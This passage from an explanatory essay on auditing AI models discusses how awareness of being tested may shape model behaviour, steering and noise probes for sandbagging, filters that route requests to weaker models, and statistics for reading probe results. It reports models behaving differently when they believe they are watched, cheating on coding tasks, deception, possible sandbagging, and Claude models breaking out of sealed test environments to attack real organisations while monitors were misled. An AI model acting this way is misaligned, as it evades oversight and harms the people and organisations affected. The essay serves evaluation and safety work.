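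A result of "no change" is informative only if the steering removed the model's belief that it was being tested, just as a Valsalva strain has to be strong enough to reduce the filling of the heart. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. With steering, Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned that it was in a test, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. The model may have avoided blackmail because it still recognised the test.

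The oracle probably overestimates how often this happened. Anthropic applied it to 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it. If each point had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the oracle would flag about 64% of transcripts in which the model had no awareness (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Measuring its false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations would help estimate how many of the remaining positives are real.

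Steering did not significantly change Opus 4.6's scores on two sets of biology questions. If the model had been sandbagging because it recognised a test, steering should have raised its scores. The result also suggests that steering had not broadly damaged the model's knowledge, though answering biology questions is a different skill from recognising misuse.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a more consistent response. In an early version of the model, the researchers suppressed three directions, one each for recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing each one moderately increased misbehaviour and reduced how often the model mentioned tests. If all three increases in misbehaviour exceeded those from five controls, the probability of that ranking by chance would be 1 in 56.

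The largest increase was again in cooperation with misuse. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, this version of Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

Suppression reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, than in earlier models. According to allthings.how, Anthropic said the finding needed further work and had not fully resolved it before the release. The company had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of its alignment assessment. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review's points that questions about evaluation awareness remained open and that the assessment had been put together under time pressure.

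| Model | Response to suppressing awareness | Main kind of misbehaviour affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up | Several kinds of misalignment |
| Opus 4.5 | Little change | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Up with one direction of four | Cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Up with all three directions | Cooperation with misuse |
| Opus 4.7 | Up, reportedly | Deception |

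These rows don't form a clear trend, because Anthropic changed the directions and the audit scenarios from one model to the next. Knowing a model's generation wouldn't have been enough to predict its response, since Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation and responded differently.

### Awareness without a direction

Anthropic has since reported a measure of how often awareness affects its models' choices. An AI investigator that can examine the model's activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema gives the figures for four recent models:

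| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages cannot be compared with the figure for Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic found awareness in 7.6% of audit turns. That figure counts single replies instead of whole transcripts and includes awareness that had no effect on the model's choices.

A post by cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving neither the direction nor the size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on behaviour. A score of 6 or more implies that this awareness affected a choice, but it might have led the model to refuse a harmful request or to treat blackmail as a move in a game. The score also comes from a judge's interpretation of the model's activations. Suppressing the awareness would test whether it caused the choice.

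Whether awareness of being tested prevents or causes misbehaviour matters a great deal for interpreting an audit. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 audit transcripts and that awareness shapes a choice in 430. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in a tenth of those 430, removing it would raise the count from 20 to 63. If awareness instead caused half of the misbehaviour, removing it would lower the count to 10. The 43% figure is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it whether removing awareness would raise or lower the count.

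The audit of Claude Opus 5.5 has the same problem. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the best audit scores of any model so far, and the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. But the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 36% of the audit transcripts, and that percentage does not show whether awareness made the scores better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

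An outside experiment offers some evidence about the direction of the newest model's response. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried the opposite probe, telling models that they were being tested. The models worked in a programming environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards, as Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

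We would expect this response if the model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested. The experiment involved no steering, so damage to the activations can't explain the result. However, the added line may have discouraged cheating by hinting that it was unwelcome, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The result also comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

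Adding the line while suppressing the test direction could distinguish between the two explanations. Cheating should return to about 34% if the line works by making the model believe it is being tested, but stay near 7% if the line works as a hint about good conduct. The experiment would still need control directions, because steering itself might increase cheating.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may have learned to avoid recognisable traps without becoming much more honest elsewhere.

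### Two readings of a rise

Suppose that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested makes it cooperate with misuse more often, and that the controls do not. The model may have been behaving well because it believed it was being tested. If so, it would behave more like the steered model with real users, when it lacked that belief, and the audit has underestimated how often it misbehaves.

Anthropic also allows that a model's sense that it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse. A crude attempt to manipulate a model looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If the same suspicion protects the model in both cases, suppressing it would weaken a defence that works in deployment.

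In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Mythos Preview was a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation in its written reasoning. A tool that translates activations into words described the situation as a safety evaluation "with escalating user manipulation". That description combines the test with the manipulation, so subtracting the model's sense that it is being tested might well remove some of its sense that it is being manipulated.

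The rises in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fit the second reading fairly well. They were largest when the model had to judge somebody else's request, and smaller for deception or power-seeking that the model would have had to start itself. If the model had been hiding bad aims of its own, deception and power-seeking should have risen more. The first reading could still be right about misuse if the model had learned to refuse harmful requests mainly when they resembled tests.

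The reported rise in deception for Opus 4.7 is harder to explain by a loss of suspicion, because a model doesn't need to recognise a malicious request to be honest on its own initiative. A loss of suspicion could still explain the rise if much of the deception came from following a system prompt that asked for it, so it matters whether the rise was in prompted or unprompted deception.

The dispute also depends partly on how often the model suspects a test in real use. Anthropic examined about 2,700 of Mythos Preview's replies in its staff's programming sessions and found internal signs of evaluation awareness in seven, or 0.3%. If the suspicion were as rare during attempts at misuse, it could do little to protect the model. But the second reading predicts that it would appear during such attempts, and ordinary programming sessions presumably contain few of them. Anthropic warns that the rate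 could be higher when more is at stake.

The directions also may not represent the belief accurately. Anthropic built an activation classifier for Mythos Preview from the same kind of contrast between prompts. The classifier's scores were noisy and agreed only weakly with the output of the tool that describes activations in words. Either method could be inaccurate. A direction that mixes awareness of being tested with general suspicion would produce the disputed results.

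### An experiment that would separate them

The two readings predict different behaviour in real attempts at misuse, so Anthropic could separate them by running the probe on recorded conversations as well as on audit scenarios. These invented figures give the share of harmful requests that a model carries out:

| Reading | Tests | Tests, awareness suppressed | Real use | Real use, awareness suppressed |
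|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour depends on believing in a test | 5% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Suppression impairs recognition of misuse | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |

The readings match in the first two columns, which correspond to what Anthropic has measured. The third column separates them without any steering, by showing whether the model behaves worse with actual users. The fourth checks the explanation. If the model already lacks the belief that it is being tested in real use, suppressing that belief should change little there, whereas damage to its recognition of misuse should make it behave worse in both tests and real use.

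The company already has the third column in its records of the model's replies. For the fourth, it could replay each conversation up to the harmful request and generate a new reply with steering, without sending that reply to anyone. It would also have to test control directions on the same conversations. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 5% from 15%, it would need about 140 independent requests in each group.

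Matching the requests would be the hard part. Audit scenarios tend to be more dramatic than real misuse, and a model may refuse a request for uranium more readily than a request for help with a small fraud. Reviewers who don't know where each request came from could rate its harmfulness, letting the researchers compare requests of similar severity. The researchers would also have to include successful misuse that the company's monitoring had missed, or the numbers in the third column would be too low.

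The truth may lie between the two readings. Suppose the model carried out 10% of harmful requests in real use, and 15% in both the tests and real use when its awareness was suppressed. Then about half of the ten-point rise in the tests would reflect behaviour that the audit had missed, and the steering would have caused the rest.

An easier check is to ask the steered model to sort requests into harmful and harmless ones, without asking it to carry them out. If it sorts them much less accurately than before, the steering has damaged its ability to recognise misuse. If it still labels them correctly but carries out more of the harmful ones, the first reading becomes more likely. The set should include legitimate requests that sound dangerous, because steering towards ordinary conversation might make the model more willing to help with everything.

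## Running and reading a probe on a deployed model

Only Anthropic could replay real Claude conversations with steering, because nobody else has access to both the conversation records and the model's activations. Most people who want to test a deployed model can only send it questions, and they often can't be sure which system is answering.

The procedure is much the same whatever access the tester has. The tester writes down the expected responses, measures how much the score varies when nothing has changed, and runs the original and altered versions side by side, recording which model gave each answer. The tester then compares the results question by question. If the response fits a suspected fault, the next probe should be able to rule out the other explanations.

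### Who can run which probe

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations, and the ability to train the model on new examples. White-box access also lets the tester change the activations and control how the training works.

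| Probe | What it needs | Outside auditor | Customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | Questions and answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | Control of the activations | Rarely | Only with published weights | Yes |
| Adding noise to the weights | The weights | Rarely | Only with published weights | Yes |
| Training on a correct answer | Permission to train | Sometimes | If the developer offers it | Yes |

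Outside auditors often get only black-box access, and developers decide whether to grant even that, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually holds the logs, the system prompt and records of which tools the model used. It can therefore remove its own system prompt, or one source of documents, and see whether the fault disappears.

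An auditor without the weights could still design a noise test and ask the developer to run it. The auditor would have to trust that the developer ran it on the model the public uses.

### The system behind the name

A model's public name refers to a whole system, including the weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools and servers. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users, then withdrew it within four days. Results from a sycophancy test run under the same name a week earlier would not have applied to the updated model.

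Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how often the system behind a model name varies. Over two months, they sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and collected the code that OpenAI attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. The steadiest name, a dated version that users would expect to stay fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the least steady returned 223. A new code doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour, and OpenAI does not publicly document exactly what the codes mean.

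A change of server can be mistaken for a small response to the probe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points across several rented servers. But two runs on one server typically differed by a similar amount, so much of that variation may have been chance.

Running the original and edited questions in the same session, in shuffled order, largely prevents a tester from mistaking the effect of an update or change of server for the effect of the edit, because any such change then affects both versions alike. A tester who wants to compare sessions can first check whether the system has changed. Some cheap methods for this use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answers, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only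 23% of the reachable services on one large gateway returned them.

The tester should also record whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and then asked whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. With reasoning on, it was about as well behaved as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often.

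Many customers could therefore probe a model by switching off its reasoning. However, the unmodified Qwen also got worse, from about 95% aligned answers to about 85%, so a fall alone does not indicate a fault. The tester has to compare the size of the fall with that in a healthy model.

### When a weaker model answers

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic says Fable has extra filters that send some requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 40%. Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs of that test, and Anthropic describes Fable's performance on hacking tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

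When the filters catch a question put to Fable, a different model answers it, and those answers can lower Fable's score. An auditor who compared Fable with Mythos could easily mistake this for sandbagging. Rewording the questions so that the filters missed them would raise the score, as the auditor would expect if Fable had been sandbagging.

Current versions still do this. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives these rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2:

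| Flagged request | What happens in Claude's apps by default |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 answers |
| Building the most advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No model answers |

The apps notify the user when they switch models and label the answer with the model that gave it. The conversation then stays with Opus, so one flagged question can affect every later answer. A tester should therefore start a new conversation for each question. Developers who use Fable through the API get no automatic switch unless they set one up. A blocked request comes back with a reason for stopping, and a scoring program that doesn't check for this might count it as a wrong answer.

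The filters also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so adding a document can trigger a switch even if the question stays the same. Anthropic updated the biology filter on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with other companies' cloud services to follow, so two testers could have got different results from the same weights in the same week.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger model gets 72% on a set of biology questions and the weaker one 42%. If the filters send 40% of the original questions to the weaker model, the score is

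0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 42 = 60%.

If flagged questions are no harder than the rest, an edit that cuts their share from 40% to 20% raises the score to 66%, though neither model has changed. A tester can check for this effect by comparing only the questions that the same model answered both times.

### Reading a rise of six points

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model is sandbagging on biology questions to avoid restrictions on its use. The auditor probes the model by adding a sentence that tells it its score won't affect its release. The score should rise if the model is sandbagging for that reason and stay the same if it isn't. On 400 questions, the score rises from 60% to 66%.

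| | Right with the sentence | Wrong with the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 204 | 36 | 240 |
| Wrong without it | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

The 304 questions with the same result both times don't help to decide whether the sentence raised the score. If it had no effect, the other 96 should be about equally likely to turn right or wrong, like coin tosses. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, compares the two counts:

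z = (60 − 36) / √(60 + 36) ≈ 2.4.

A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance between 1 and 2% of the time. Treating the two runs as using different questions would give a z of about 1.8, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation in difficulty between questions. The 95% range for the true rise is still wide, from about 1 to 11 points.

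The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If the 400 were 100 questions in four wordings, and the four wordings always changed together, z would be only 1.2. Kaplan avoids this mistake by treating the paraphrases of a question as one unit.

A z of 2.4 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the model was sandbagging. The likelihood ratio, measured on models whose fault is known, determines how much the result should raise the auditor's suspicion. The next probe should distinguish between the remaining explanations.

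| Possible explanation | Next probe or check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat both versions on 400 new questions | The rise disappears |
| The system changed between runs | Run both versions again, shuffled together | The rise disappears |
| Different filtering | Compare questions answered by the same model | The rise disappears |
| Any extra sentence helps | Add a neutral sentence of similar length | The score rises as much |
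| More readable answers | Mark the answers by hand, ignoring their format | The rise disappears |
| More careful work | Ask for careful work without mentioning release | The score rises as much |
| Sandbagging to avoid restrictions | Say that a high score will lead to restrictions | The score falls below 60% |

The auditor should start with the filtering and the format, because the existing answers may be enough to check both. The last probe is a stricter test because it predicts a fall in performance, which better formatting gives no reason to expect. Similarly, the change in a heart murmur should reverse when the patient stops straining. An honest model might still take the new sentence as a hint to do badly, so the auditor should try it on healthy models first.

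If the score hadn't changed, the auditor would need to know how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, a change that a test would detect 80% of the time. In this example it is about 7 points, so the auditor was somewhat lucky to detect a rise of 6. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

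### Why ten probes need a stricter standard

At the usual 5% level, a probe with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If a tester tries ten such probes and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The errors may not be independent, for instance if all ten probes use the same questions. The chance of at least one false alarm is then usually lower, but several may occur together and seem to confirm one another.

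One remedy is to test each of the ten probes at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. This requires a z of about 2.8, so the rise in the example would not count if it were the best result of ten. The tester could instead treat the ten probes as a search and repeat only the most promising one on new questions. Kaplan did something similar when he ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of misalignment, then wrote new questions for the two that had shown the clearest shifts. On self-interest, the fall shrank from about 18 points to 12, as we would expect when a researcher picks a result because it is large.

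Writing down the predicted directions beforehand also reduces false alarms. Half of the 5% false-alarm rate comes from rises and half from falls, so counting only the predicted direction lowers the chance of a false alarm across ten independent probes to 22%. Having written predictions also stops the tester from reading both a rise and a fall as signs of sandbagging.

An outside auditor could leave the dated predictions with a third party instead of with the developer. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who knows the probes could tune a changed system to give the old responses.

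### If the model notices the probe

A language model might be able to choose its response if it can tell that someone is probing it. This makes the test less secure than listening for a heart murmur, which a patient can't make louder or softer at will, even knowing what the doctor is listening for.

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, researchers at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They showed each model two sentences, added noise to its activations while it processed one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. With enough noise, every model answered correctly at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

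To check whether the noise made the models pick the disturbed sentence regardless of the question, the researchers also asked easy questions about the sentences' topics, such as which one was about animals. At moderate noise levels, the models located the noise and still answered over 95% of the topic questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B did both only within a very narrow range of noise levels.

The models were much worse at naming the disturbance. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of distinguishing noise from dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Developers have used dropout mainly in training, so the researchers suggest that a model could use it to recognise when it is being trained. They consider this signal fairly easy to remove.

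The question stated that one sentence had been disturbed, and these models had an undisturbed sentence for comparison. Noise in the weights affects how a model processes everything it reads, so it might be harder to detect. The study also does not show that a model would detect noise without being asked about it, or that detecting it would change the model's behaviour.

If a sandbagging model noticed the noise, it could hold back more firmly and keep its score low. The noise test would then miss more sandbagging models, but a rise in score would still be about as strong a sign of sandbagging, since an honest model has no obvious reason to fake one. Detection is a bigger problem when the tester steers a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, because the steering itself could reveal the test. A tester could find the weakest disturbance that the model reliably detects and check whether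 the response also appears at lower strengths.

Kaplan looked for a similar problem with ordinary questions. Two AI judges rated how much each question looked like part of a test, and drift was as large on the most test-like questions as on the others. This is mildly reassuring, but he does not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

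In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three of the four cases mentioned earlier, in which Claude models entered real systems through a connection left open by mistake. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. In August, Anthropic found the fourth case in records that the review had missed. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases.

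Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. It revised that view after what amounts to a provocation test, in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded incidents with edited evidence. If Mythos 5 was attacking because it believed the targets were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have reduced the attacks.

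Anthropic found that these signs made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

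Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for its own tests and its partners'. Most of the rules address something that went wrong in these incidents.

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Block internet access by default, and check before every evaluation | Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models look for other routes when they can't reach the intended target |
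| Give limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment | The models had been told, wrongly, that they had no internet access |
| Say which targets and actions the test allows | The prompts set no limits on where to search |
| Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model breaks the limits | Single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours |

The monitor should check actions and network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's newer after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when tested on it, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

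The tester should also decide in advance who can stop the whole series of tests and who must be told about an accident. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Four days later, it notified its partner and began contacting the affected organisations.

These rules matter for milder probes too, because steering, noise and extra training can all make a model behave in ways its developer hasn't seen. It is safer to run these probes on a separate copy with invented data than on the service customers use. If the model normally uses tools, another model can simulate the tools' results, as Anthropic did when it tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat.

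But simulation makes the result harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic now works with outside evaluators to establish whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds the agreed limits.
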